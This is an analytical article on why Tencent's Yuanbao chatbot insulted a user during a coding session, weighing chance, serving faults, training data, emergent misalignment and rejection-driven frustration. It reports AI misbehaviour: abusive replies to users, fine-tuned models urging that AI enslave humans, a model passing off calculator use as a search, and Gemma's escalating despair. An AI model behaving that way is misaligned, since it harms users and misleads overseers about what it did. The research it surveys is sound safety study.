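Both inputs are guesses, and the result moves in step with them. Five replies per user would mean 10 insults a day. A chance of one in a billion would mean one insult every 50 days. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do the same sum for a service with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm, which comes to one harmful reply a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is lower, about 63%, because some days have several.)

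Tencent could be right that the insults were rare even if its model insulted somebody every day. The publicly known cases aren't enough to establish the rate, because many insults would go unreported.

### Two insults in two hours

Jianghan's count of two insults is much harder to explain by chance. If the two hours contained 40 replies, each with the same independent one-in-10-million chance of being an insult, there would be 780 possible pairs of replies. The chance that both replies in a given pair are insults is one in 100 trillion, so the chance of a double insult in the session is about 8 in a trillion. With a million such sessions every day, Yuanbao would produce a double insult about once in 350 years. A million sessions of 40 replies would take twice the daily traffic assumed above, so the expected wait would be even longer.

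It is perhaps fairer to take the first insult as given, because nobody would have heard of Jianghan without it. The chance of another insult among the remaining 39 replies is then still only about one in 256,000.

The weak point of this calculation is the assumed rate. A double insult depends on the square of it, so the wait falls quickly if insults are more common:

| Chance per reply | Insults a day | Average wait for a session with two |
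|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 4 | 350 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 40 | 3.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 400 | 13 days |

*(Assumes a million sessions of 40 replies a day, with every reply independent.)*

At a rate of one in 100,000, chance would be a reasonable explanation for the insults. But Yuanbao would then be insulting 400 people a day, and it would be hard to explain why The Star found no earlier reports.

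Replies may not all carry the same risk. If two sessions in a million are faulty, and each reply in those sessions has a 5% chance of being an insult, the overall rate is still one in 10 million, or four insults a day. But a faulty session has about a 60% chance of containing at least two insults, so a case like Jianghan's would occur roughly once a day instead of once in 350 years.

If Jianghan counted correctly, the two insults probably shared a cause. The first insult may have stayed in the context and made the second more likely, or both replies may have come from the same faulty server, model version or hidden instruction. It would help to know whether Jianghan opened a new conversation between the two insults, because that would normally have removed the first from the context.

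The February case also followed several revisions, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). This is only weak evidence of a common cause across the two users, because long conversations contain more replies and would account for a large share of insults even if every reply were equally likely to contain one.

### Why testing misses rare replies

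Suppose Tencent's testers read n replies before a release and found no insults. If the true rate of insults is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so the testers could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 3/n.

Ten thousand clean replies would therefore rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000. At 20 million replies a day, there could still be up to 6,000 insults daily. To lower the limit to 1 in 10 million, Tencent would need 30 million clean replies, which is a day and a half of the assumed traffic, and a reliable way to check them all. The limit also applies only to the kinds of conversation tested, so a test of 30 million short questions about the weather would reveal little about the risk of insults in a two-hour coding session.

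Angell and colleagues measured how much a small test can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, first collecting one reply per request and then 10,000. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27.1%. These percentages don't carry over to Yuanbao, because the study's requests asked for something harmful and Jianghan's did not, but a small test of Yuanbao can also miss rare outputs.

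Angell and colleagues also had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. The paraphrases weren't meant to trick the model being tested, but the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. In one case, Phi-4's estimated risk went from 5 in a trillion to about 1 in 700. This supports the idea that a low average rate can hide a few contexts where the rate is high. Testing Jianghan's request in slightly different words could therefore wrongly suggest there is no problem.

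Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They alter a copy of the model to misbehave often, sample from the copy, and weight each bad reply by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the copy. A company could use this method to estimate how often its model insults users. If a copy altered to be rude insulted the user in one reply out of 10, and each insult was a million times more likely from the copy than from the normal model, the estimate for the normal model would be one in 10 million. In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They did not test multi-turn conversations, and the method requires access to the model's parameters, which Tencent has for Hunyuan and for any copy of R1 on its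 own servers.

### Forecasting failures before release

Another approach is to estimate the risk in a small set of conversations and extrapolate to a large one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) begins with the "elicitation probability", the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a single reply, because a query with a one-in-10,000 risk will usually look safe until someone samples it thousands of times.

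Jones and colleagues then look only at the riskiest queries. The worst query in a larger sample tends to be riskier, and they found that its risk rises in a regular way. If p is that risk, the logarithm of p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the expected worst risk is 1 in 10⁶ among 100 queries and 1 in 10⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Another fall of a third gives about 1 in 460 for 10,000 queries, and one more gives about 1 in 60 for 100,000. To make a forecast, they take the logarithm of the 10 highest risks in the test set twice, fit a line to the results and extend it.

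The researchers mostly tested requests to Anthropic's Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

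Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is faster than sampling replies and judging them. Tencent could apply this method to Yuanbao by taking a thousand real coding conversations and calculating the probability that the next reply begins with "get lost", without waiting for the model to write it. But an insult can be worded in many ways, and a fixed phrase misses most of them. The forecasts also rest on only 10 data points and assume that future conversations resemble the tested ones. If a new feature led people to ask for revisions much more often, the forecasts could be wrong.

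OpenAI has since tried a more direct method, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. The studies covered about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast of how often a fault would occur was off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much further off. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that one fault, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times as common after release as forecast.

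Replaying real conversations makes tests more realistic, but it can still miss very rare faults. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages, which is 50 times the rate assumed here for Yuanbao's insults. An insult that occurs once in 10 million messages would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations. Replays would also miss a new model's tendency to become curt over ten turns, because the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, though they were measuring much more common faults.

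Methods for still rarer events exist mainly for small models. Dorman and colleagues measured how often a model trained on children's stories wrote something very hard to read. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in models with one to four layers. They turned off random sampling, so the rarity came entirely from the input. Some older methods that search for a triggering input often found none and estimated the probability as zero when it was not.

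### What would an output filter cost?

Even if testing can't find every insult, a filter can stop some before the user reads them. A typical filter model gives each reply a hostility score, and the company blocks replies that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more insults but also blocks more harmless replies.

If two of every 20 million daily replies were insults, even a good filter would block mostly harmless replies. Suppose it caught 99% of insults and wrongly blocked one harmless reply in 1,000. It would miss an insult about once in 50 days, but it would also block 20,000 harmless replies a day, about 10,000 for each real insult. A more lenient filter might catch half the insults and wrongly block one harmless reply in a million. It would block about 20 harmless replies a day and let through one insult.

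Harmless replies can look hostile, as when a user asks for a villain's dialogue, a translation of an angry email or an explanation of a swear word. Williams and colleagues report that an automated grader flagged harassment (hostile text aimed at any person or group, except text covered by a separate hate category) in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At that rate, a service with 20 million replies a day would produce nearly 13,000 flagged replies daily. ChatGPT's users and rules differ from Yuanbao's, and the figure doesn't show how many of those replies insulted the user. Still, finding two insults with a general filter for hostile language would mean searching through about that many replies.

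A company can reduce the harm from false alarms by limiting where the filter is strict. A reply that fixes code almost never has a legitimate reason to include abuse addressed to "you", so a low threshold would block fewer legitimate replies there than in fiction. The company can also have the model write a new reply instead of showing a stock message, so that a false alarm only delays the user by a few seconds. In the faulty sessions imagined above, where each reply had a 5% chance of being an insult, a second attempt would be clean 95% of the time.

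The filter may also act too late, because "get lost" may already be on the screen before the filter has processed the whole sentence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) proposes a check partway through a reply. The check inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the unfinished text, and the model's internal activity at those markers shows clearly whether the text so far is harmful. This can stop a harmful reply even when much of it has been written. The paper covers dangerous content, so someone would have to test whether the check also detects rudeness.

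How strict to be depends on which error does more harm. Parulekar and Liu found that this affects even the choice of method for estimating rare events. A method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, while their own was usually better when both errors counted about equally. For Tencent, the missed insults in January led to international news coverage and a public apology. Interrupting twenty thousand coding sessions a day would probably have drawn less coverage but annoyed far more people.

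### Could a serving fault have caused the insults?

The explanations so far apply to a model running as intended. The best-documented faults in serving a model are three bugs that lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025.

One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. At its worst, during one hour on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another bug, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted the choice of tokens for several days in late August and, on Sonnet 4, until 2 September. The last bug, an error in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for the hardware), interfered with the top-k step and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

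The symptoms of Anthropic's faults were mostly unlike Yuanbao's. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes stray Thai or Chinese characters and syntax errors in code. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that some answers were weaker than they should have been. Neither account mentions fluent abuse. There is no reason to expect a fault that corrupts the choice of tokens to favour rude ones, and if it continued through a whole reply, it would also spoil the grammar.

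The fault could produce a fluent insult by inserting a single hostile token and then stopping, so that the model, working normally again, continued in the same tone. But most wrong tokens would not be hostile. If one token in 1,000 could set off an insult, there would be about 999 replies with some other oddity for every insulting one. Jianghan would then probably have seen broken words or stray characters during those two hours, and none of the reports mentions any.

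A routing fault fits better. If Yuanbao's software had sent Jianghan's messages to the wrong model, such as a test version with little post-training, the replies could have been fluent, on topic and rude. A fault that attached the wrong hidden instructions could have had the same effect, much as xAI's accidental return to old instructions did with Grok. Routing could also explain why there were two insults. In Anthropic's routing fault, once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too.

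The objection is that other people would have used the same server. A busy server handles thousands of conversations, so users besides Jianghan should have been insulted too, unless it was a small test machine or only certain contexts triggered the insults. The January reports describe no other user being insulted, which is evidence against a large routing fault but doesn't rule out a small one.

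Tencent's logs could help settle this, but searching them might take longer than the day or so Tencent took to reply to Jianghan's post. Users noticed Claude's problems in August, but Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), did not announce that the company had found the causes until 12 September. Anthropic had many complaints to compare, but the mixed symptoms of three overlapping bugs still confused its engineers.

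## Could the insults have come from how the model was trained?

Within days of the insults, an industry analyst whom Li does not name blamed "contaminated training data" and guessed that the model had picked up offensive language from programmers' notes. "Notes" is probably a translation of *zhùshì* (注释), the word for the comments that programmers write in their code to explain it.

The analyst was speculating, but part of the guess is almost certainly right. Yuanbao's model must have learned "SB" and "get lost" somewhere, by far most likely in pre-training. It is harder to explain why the model used them on Jianghan even though it was later trained to be polite.

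### What programmers write to each other

Pre-training text might include a forum thread in which a beginner reports that a button ignores double-clicks, and somebody replies, "Can't you read the manual?" After training on many such threads, the model assigns hostile replies roughly the probability they have in real threads, and a higher one after the kinds of question that tend to annoy people. Training on public chat logs has the same effect, but the messages are shorter and contain more swearing.

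Programmers may curse a client's demand in a code comment, so "SB需求", a complaint about a requirement, could easily come from one. "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?" are replies to a person, which code comments rarely are, so forums, code reviews and group chats are more likely sources for them.

*The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon* (2021) found that buggy code and poor explanations often set off rude comments in code reviews, in which a project's maintainers decide whether to accept other people's changes. One maintainer asked, "Did you actually test this?", which is close to Yuanbao's question about debugging. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025) found swear words even in the names programmers gave to variables and methods, so a model can learn profanity from code without any comments.

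For *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025), Sarker, Turzo and Bosu ran an automatic toxicity detector over 101.5 million comments from 2,828 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Profanity was the most common kind of abuse, followed by trolling and insults. Gaming projects were seven times as toxic as others, while projects with a corporate sponsor were less toxic.

In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) labelled 124,757 GitHub conversations and found that 0.76% were toxic. Toxicity was more common in long threads and in discussions of rejected changes. The definition includes dismissive and mocking remarks, so most of these conversations were probably milder than Yuanbao's insults. Still, a chatbot that was toxic at the same rate would be toxic in 7,600 of every million conversations.

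Developers try to remove abuse from training data, but filters miss a lot of it. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked C4, a large collection of English text already filtered with a list of bad words. A search for offensive terms flagged only 0.01% of the documents, but a model trained to recognise toxic language found at least one toxic sentence in 5.75%. Larger models can also miss hostility in technical discussions. Rahman and colleagues gave 898 conversations to Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, and it found only 101 of the 202 toxic ones.

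Chinese data has the same problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ChineseWebText 2.0*, describe a 3.8-terabyte collection of Chinese web text. Their first filter removed any text in which sensitive words made up more than half the characters of a line. A line such as "这是什么SB需求" ("what kind of idiotic request is this") would pass even if the list included "SB", because those letters are only two of its eight characters. A trained model then labelled 3.16 gigabytes of the remaining text as toxic, which is about one part in 1,200 but still roughly a billion Chinese characters. Zhang and colleagues left this text in the collection with a warning label, so each developer can decide whether to use it.

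None of this shows what Tencent or DeepSeek removed from their data. But if the insults came from pre-training text, they should sound like things Chinese internet users write, and the January replies do. The complaint about a "requirement" even sounds like something a programmer would write. The February obscenity about the user's mother has nothing to do with programming, so programmers' notes would not explain both cases.

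The analyst's explanation also applies to every large model, since they all learn from some abusive text, yet nearly all chatbot replies are polite. Abusive pre-training data can explain where the words came from, but not why Yuanbao insulted one user twice in two hours.

"Contaminated" would better describe the example conversations used in post-training, because the model learns to copy those directly. Suppose Tencent had 100,000 example replies about code and one of them told the user to get lost. A model that matched the examples exactly would do the same in about one of every 100,000 coding replies, or 10 times a day if it wrote a million coding replies daily. Later stages of post-training would probably reduce the number. Tencent could search for such an example in an afternoon, but there is no public evidence that it had one.

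### Why training in politeness leaves the abuse in place

Gehman and colleagues showed in 2020 that the language models of the time could produce toxic text even after a harmless opening. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) adapted their test by machine-translating the English openings and adding 231 comments from Dcard, a Taiwanese forum. Each comment was cut at its first punctuation mark or line break, the model continued from there, and an automatic classifier scored the result.

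Tests like these suit a model that only continues text, but they reveal little about an assistant with extensive post-training. There seem to be no recent published measurements of how often Chinese assistants insult people who make harmless requests.

Post-training makes insults much rarer, but the last few are hard to remove because scoring can only penalize an insult that appears in one of the model's practice replies. If the chance of an insult has fallen to one in a million per reply and the developer scores 500,000 more replies, there is about a 61% chance that none of them contains one. Training against milder rudeness also reduces worse insults, but probably less well in conversations unlike those the developer used.

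Developers also want a model to still understand abusive language after training. An assistant has to recognise when a message is angry, and a company may use the same model to moderate a forum. Post-training therefore has to teach the model when to use such words, which is harder than deleting them.

If incomplete post-training caused the January insults, they should be rare and appear in unusual contexts. The lack of earlier reports fits this, and so do two insults in one session if something in Jianghan's conversation was unusual. But fixing a double-click bug is a very ordinary coding request, and the reports describe nothing strange in the prompts. The pasted code or the hidden instructions could still have contained something unusual.

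### Finding impoliteness inside a model

Researchers can check more directly whether a model can still be rude after post-training. In 2025, a team that included Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which represent a character trait as a direction in the model's internal numbers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to four traits, including impoliteness.

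To find the vector for impoliteness, researchers first have the model answer the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one asking for rudeness and the other for politeness. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it shows the intended tone, and for whether it makes sense. The researchers discard the replies that fail. For the rest, they record the list of numbers that the model calculates for each token at one layer, and average the lists over the reply. The vector is a simple subtraction:

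impoliteness vector = average list for rude replies − average list for polite replies

If the averages had only two numbers, say (3, 1) for rude replies and (1, 2) for polite ones, the vector would be (2, −1). Real lists have thousands of numbers. Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's numbers while it writes should make it ruder, and subtracting it should make the model more polite. Researchers can also estimate how rude a new reply is by measuring how far its numbers point in the vector's direction.

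Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this to 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from different points in its pre-training. The vectors became usable within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Vectors from early versions still changed the finished assistant's behaviour, so post-training had not erased the direction, though it had weakened the effect. The impoliteness vector weakened when the model learned from example conversations, which are nearly always polite. The vectors for evil and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) weakened only later, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies.

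The same general pattern appeared in a second open model, Apertus-8B. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two more, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Impoliteness was "steerable" in both, meaning they showed little of it by default but much more when the researchers added the vector. All four models are far smaller than Hunyuan or R1, and adding a vector is an artificial intervention that no user can make. The experiments show that a polite model can still be capable of rudeness, but not how often it becomes rude without that intervention.

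Persona vectors can also reduce a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes subtracting the vector from a finished model to suppress behaviour that later training accidentally introduced. Most of the measured results concern sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, achieved 68% of the reduction in sycophancy produced by a vector built for that purpose in one model, and 98% in another. The vectors' strength had to be adjusted for each task, and the researchers did not test whether the models kept their general abilities.

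A newer method adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Training then pushes the model's own parameters less towards that trait, because the vector already supplies it. The method's developers preferred it because the model kept more of its abilities, but *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that they had not tested whether it weakened refusals of dangerous requests.

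Tencent could use the gauge on Jianghan's conversation, since it has access to the model's parameters. If the impoliteness reading was already high before the first rude word, something in the context had pushed the model towards hostility. If the reading was normal until one unlikely token and then jumped, chance in sampling would be a better explanation. The company has not said whether it tried anything like this.

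### Could flawed training have changed the model's whole character?

On 14 January 2026, less than two weeks after Jianghan's post, *Nature* published an experiment in which training on insecure code made a model hostile to people. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks whose example answers contained security flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended.

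The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model a selected set of questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were harmful or otherwise unacceptable, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended violence. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and they also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

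The apparent purpose of the code mattered. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching. One explanation is that a malicious character would slip flaws into someone's program without telling them. The model could easily fit the examples by becoming more likely to act as that character, and it would then do so when answering other questions too.

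Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found support for this inside GPT-4o. They used software that breaks the model's internal numbers into millions of features, and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. They named the most influential one the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. Several other influential features involved sarcasm, and one responded to scathing reviews.

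Wang and colleagues got the same effect with wrong advice about health, law and car repair instead of bad code. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes another experiment, in which a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to respond as if it were the 19th century. Cleaner pre-training data may not protect a model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different pre-training data, and all four became misaligned after narrow training on bad examples, including those that had behaved best beforehand.

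For this to explain Yuanbao's insults, Tencent or DeepSeek would have had to train the model on a set of harmful or deceptive examples, miss the change in tests, and release it. No public evidence suggests that either company did. A few bad examples would probably not have been enough. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, even mild misalignment appeared only once about 75% of the answers were insecure, though with health advice it appeared once about 25% were wrong.

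Real programmers' mistakes also had much less effect than artificial ones. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects, and on several other sets of human writing. Some of the resulting models gave malicious answers, but also many incoherent ones. Among versions that stayed coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. This counts against the idea that sloppy code from the internet made Yuanbao abusive.

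Emergent misalignment also fits the January facts poorly. A model with emergent misalignment should give harmful answers on many subjects and to many people. Jianghan reported insults while asking for code, and TechNode, though it mentions multiple users, also describes insults only during requests for code changes. Yuanbao did not recommend violence or express a wish to rule over people, and its suggestion to use a plugin was reasonable. Betley and colleagues measured malicious content, whereas the January replies were mainly rude. Malice and rudeness may be related, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during pre-training, but evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other.

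A much weaker version of the effect is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although their misalignment tests still gave a score of zero. A small error in Tencent's data might have made hostile replies slightly more likely without any test revealing it. This is conjecture, and one rude conversation can't confirm it.

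If Tencent found such a problem, the extra training to fix it could have been short. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned.

### Does a more human tone make insults likelier?

Tencent wanted Yuanbao to sound more like a person. In February 2025 it announced that users could choose between DeepSeek's model and Tencent's own reasoning model, and that with these two the chatbot's writing was "more 'human'" (Lin, 2025, *China's Tencent says its trialling own AI reasoning model alongside DeepSeek*). By December readers were mistaking Yuanbao's comments for an employee's. The insults came soon afterwards, so one might suspect a connection.

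Training a model on casual, lifelike replies could plausibly lead to insults in two ways. Human conversation includes irritation as well as warmth, so this training might make some rude replies more likely. It might also weaken a protection, because learning from polite examples suppressed impoliteness in OLMo-3, and examples full of slang and teasing might suppress it less. Neither idea seems to have been tested directly on a chatbot's insults.

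The best-known research on warm models concerns accuracy, and it found them too agreeable, which is almost the opposite of telling a user to get lost. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer replies. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

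Even the loss of accuracy may have another cause. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained models on 15,870 conversations between people and ChatGPT, using either the original replies or versions rewritten in a warm tone. In the DeepSeek-R1 model, the share of correct answers to school maths problems fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Most of the loss therefore came from training on a different kind of text, whatever its tone.

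Shi and colleagues did not count insults, but they did score how empathetic the models were when replying to people who wanted emotional support:

| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Training for warmth raised the score in all three models, though barely in Qwen3-8B, and training without a special tone lowered it. These scores are averages, which can improve even while very rare replies get worse. But they give no reason to think that deliberately training a model to be warm makes it hostile.

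Training a model to sound human is different from training it to sound warm, however, and the evidence on human-written examples is a little more worrying. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could become slightly incoherent and ill-behaved after only five to ten steps of training on ordinary human text. When one version, trained on harmless Python functions, was asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it began with polite suggestions and ended by recommending that the user urinate on the grass "to assert dominance". The problem shrank when GPT-4o lightly rewrote the human examples before training. The researchers suspect that the original text was too unlike what the model would have written itself.

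If Tencent had trained Yuanbao on replies by real people, a similar effect might have made it less polite. It would probably also have given odd or garbled answers in many conversations, with only an occasional rude one. The January replies were fluent, and Jianghan did not report other strange output.

If Yuanbao had a humanlike persona with a tendency to get irritated, sarcasm and impatience should be much more common than outright abuse, and users should have seen hundreds of curt replies for every "get lost". Reports from December instead describe comments that people found charming. Those comments appeared in public, where Tencent may have used different instructions or even a different model, so they are an imperfect guide to how Yuanbao behaved in a private coding session.

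Tencent could test the connection by giving the same few thousand coding conversations to versions of the model from before and after the tone training. It should count impatient replies as well as insults, because a change in behavior that occurs once in a thousand replies would take far fewer conversations to detect than a change in behavior that occurs once in 10 million.

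## Can repeated requests for changes make a model hostile?

Yuanbao's January insults sound like those of a programmer whose client has asked for too many changes. The chatbot complained about wasted time and told Jianghan to make the changes alone. Repeated requests for revisions could help produce such a reply, because a language model continues the whole conversation, not just the latest message.

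When a beginner on a forum rejects a fix for the fifth time, the next reply is more likely to be irritable than the first. A model that learned from such threads may follow the same pattern, even after it has been trained to be polite.

People do tend to get ruder as a conversation with a chatbot goes on. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for hostility towards chatbots. Attempts to talk a model out of its rules were most common in the first message, while insults and threats became more common as the session went on. Users were also more likely to turn hostile just after the chatbot apologised. The search was crude, and a check of a sample confirmed only 30% of the insults it had flagged.

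That study found anger in the person asking for help, but in Jianghan's case the abuse came from the chatbot doing the work. Rahman and colleagues found that toxicity is more common in long GitHub threads and in discussions of rejected changes. Their finding is closer to this case because people asking for work and people doing it both write in those threads.

### How one hostile reply leads to another

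A hostile reply stays in the context, where it can make another more likely. Language models tend to repeat what the context already repeats. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a test of this in models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it.

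A tone can probably spread in the same way, since a sudden return to courtesy after an insult would be odd in most human writing. The hidden instructions to be courteous may also lose influence as the conversation grows, since they stay the same length. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds.

### What happens when a model is always wrong?

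The best evidence on repeated rejection comes from Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave nine models tasks and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Many tasks were number puzzles with no solution, so the models could not stop the rejections by answering correctly. Others were simple questions, such as the capital of France, or requests from real chat logs. Each conversation had three to eight turns, and most of the rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again."

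Another model scored each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (a complete breakdown). A score of 5 or more counted as high frustration. The scores measure the wording of the replies and don't show whether a model feels anything.

Only Google's models often reached high scores. Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download, did so more often than Gemini, which runs Google's chatbot. In the eight-turn puzzles, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma-3-27B showed high frustration, compared with less than 1% for each model from another developer. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. With the requests from chat logs, no model reached 5 before the third turn. The other developers' models included Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen, but not Hunyuan or DeepSeek.

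Soligo and colleagues then changed one part of the puzzle conversations at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Gemma's replies with high frustration |
|---|---|
| Rejections, with the full history | About 80% by turn 5 |
| Rejections, with Gemma's earlier replies hidden | About 14% by turn 5 |
| "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejections | Almost none |
| Rejections, with the history pasted into one message | 77% by turn 8 |

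The rejections started Gemma's frustration, and its own earlier replies made it much worse. Failing at a puzzle for several turns was not enough to cause it.

Gemma's tendency to despair came largely from post-training. The researchers had models continue the same half-written replies before and after that stage. Before it, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were about equally prone to despair. Post-training reduced the tendency in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. When a puzzle answer began neutrally, 2% of Gemma's continuations became highly frustrated before post-training and 6% did after it. None of Qwen's or OLMo's did after post-training.

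Soligo and colleagues had no access to Gemma's training data, so they couldn't identify what had caused this. Even with the data, the cause might have been hard to spot. For *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to create 6,575 training sets that read like ordinary examples but give a model one of eight unexpected behaviours. In a test with 64 of these training sets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

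### Training a model to stay calm

A small amount of extra training nearly eliminated Gemma's highly frustrated replies, which fell from 35% to 0.3% on average across the tests, including those without puzzles. Soligo and colleagues collected 280 pairs of replies, each pair containing a calm and a frustrated answer to the same puzzle. They then trained Gemma to make the calm answer more likely relative to the frustrated one, a method called direct preference optimisation. Gemma's scores in maths and reasoning did not fall. Training on calm replies alone did not work, and it made Gemma's answers longer, which may have left more room for emotional language.

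Even the calmer Gemma often continued in a frustrated tone once a reply had started that way. When the researchers gave it most of an extremely frustrated reply to finish, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

Shah, in *Gemma Gets Help* (2026), extended the test to 20 turns. On maths puzzles, Gemma 3's average score rose from about 1 to 8, and in 49% of conversations it used a self-deletion command offered in its instructions. In conversations that had already become frustrated, Shah also rewrote all of Gemma's earlier replies to be calm. High frustration returned within five to seven more turns. Shah concluded that the frustration comes from the situation each time rather than from the conversation history.

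The two experiments differ in method, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one with hidden replies. Shah rewrote only the old replies, so new frustrated ones could build up and restart the loop, while Soligo and colleagues hid every earlier reply throughout. Both results make sense if rejection starts the frustration and the model's own replies speed it up.

Shah reduced the frustration with a different kind of training. Each of 1,868 examples paired a long history of rejections with a calm answer, usually one that Gemma had written when given only the question. This taught the model to answer as if the rejections had not happened. Afterwards, none of its replies at turn 20 showed high frustration.

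Newer models may need less correction. Dhoot and Shah, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma* (2026), found Gemma 4 much calmer than Gemma 3, although its frustration still rose over the conversation. When they edited the first six replies to sound frustrated, Gemma 3 continued in that tone, while Gemma 4 mostly dropped it. How likely a hostile reply in the context is to lead to another therefore depends on the model.

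### Despair is not the same as hostility

Gemma mostly expressed despair about itself, as when it wrote that it was "failing spectacularly", which is very different from telling a user to get lost. In a separate test, another model tried to provoke anger, fear, depression and frustration in several open models. Gemma scored highest on fear, depression and frustration, but not on anger.

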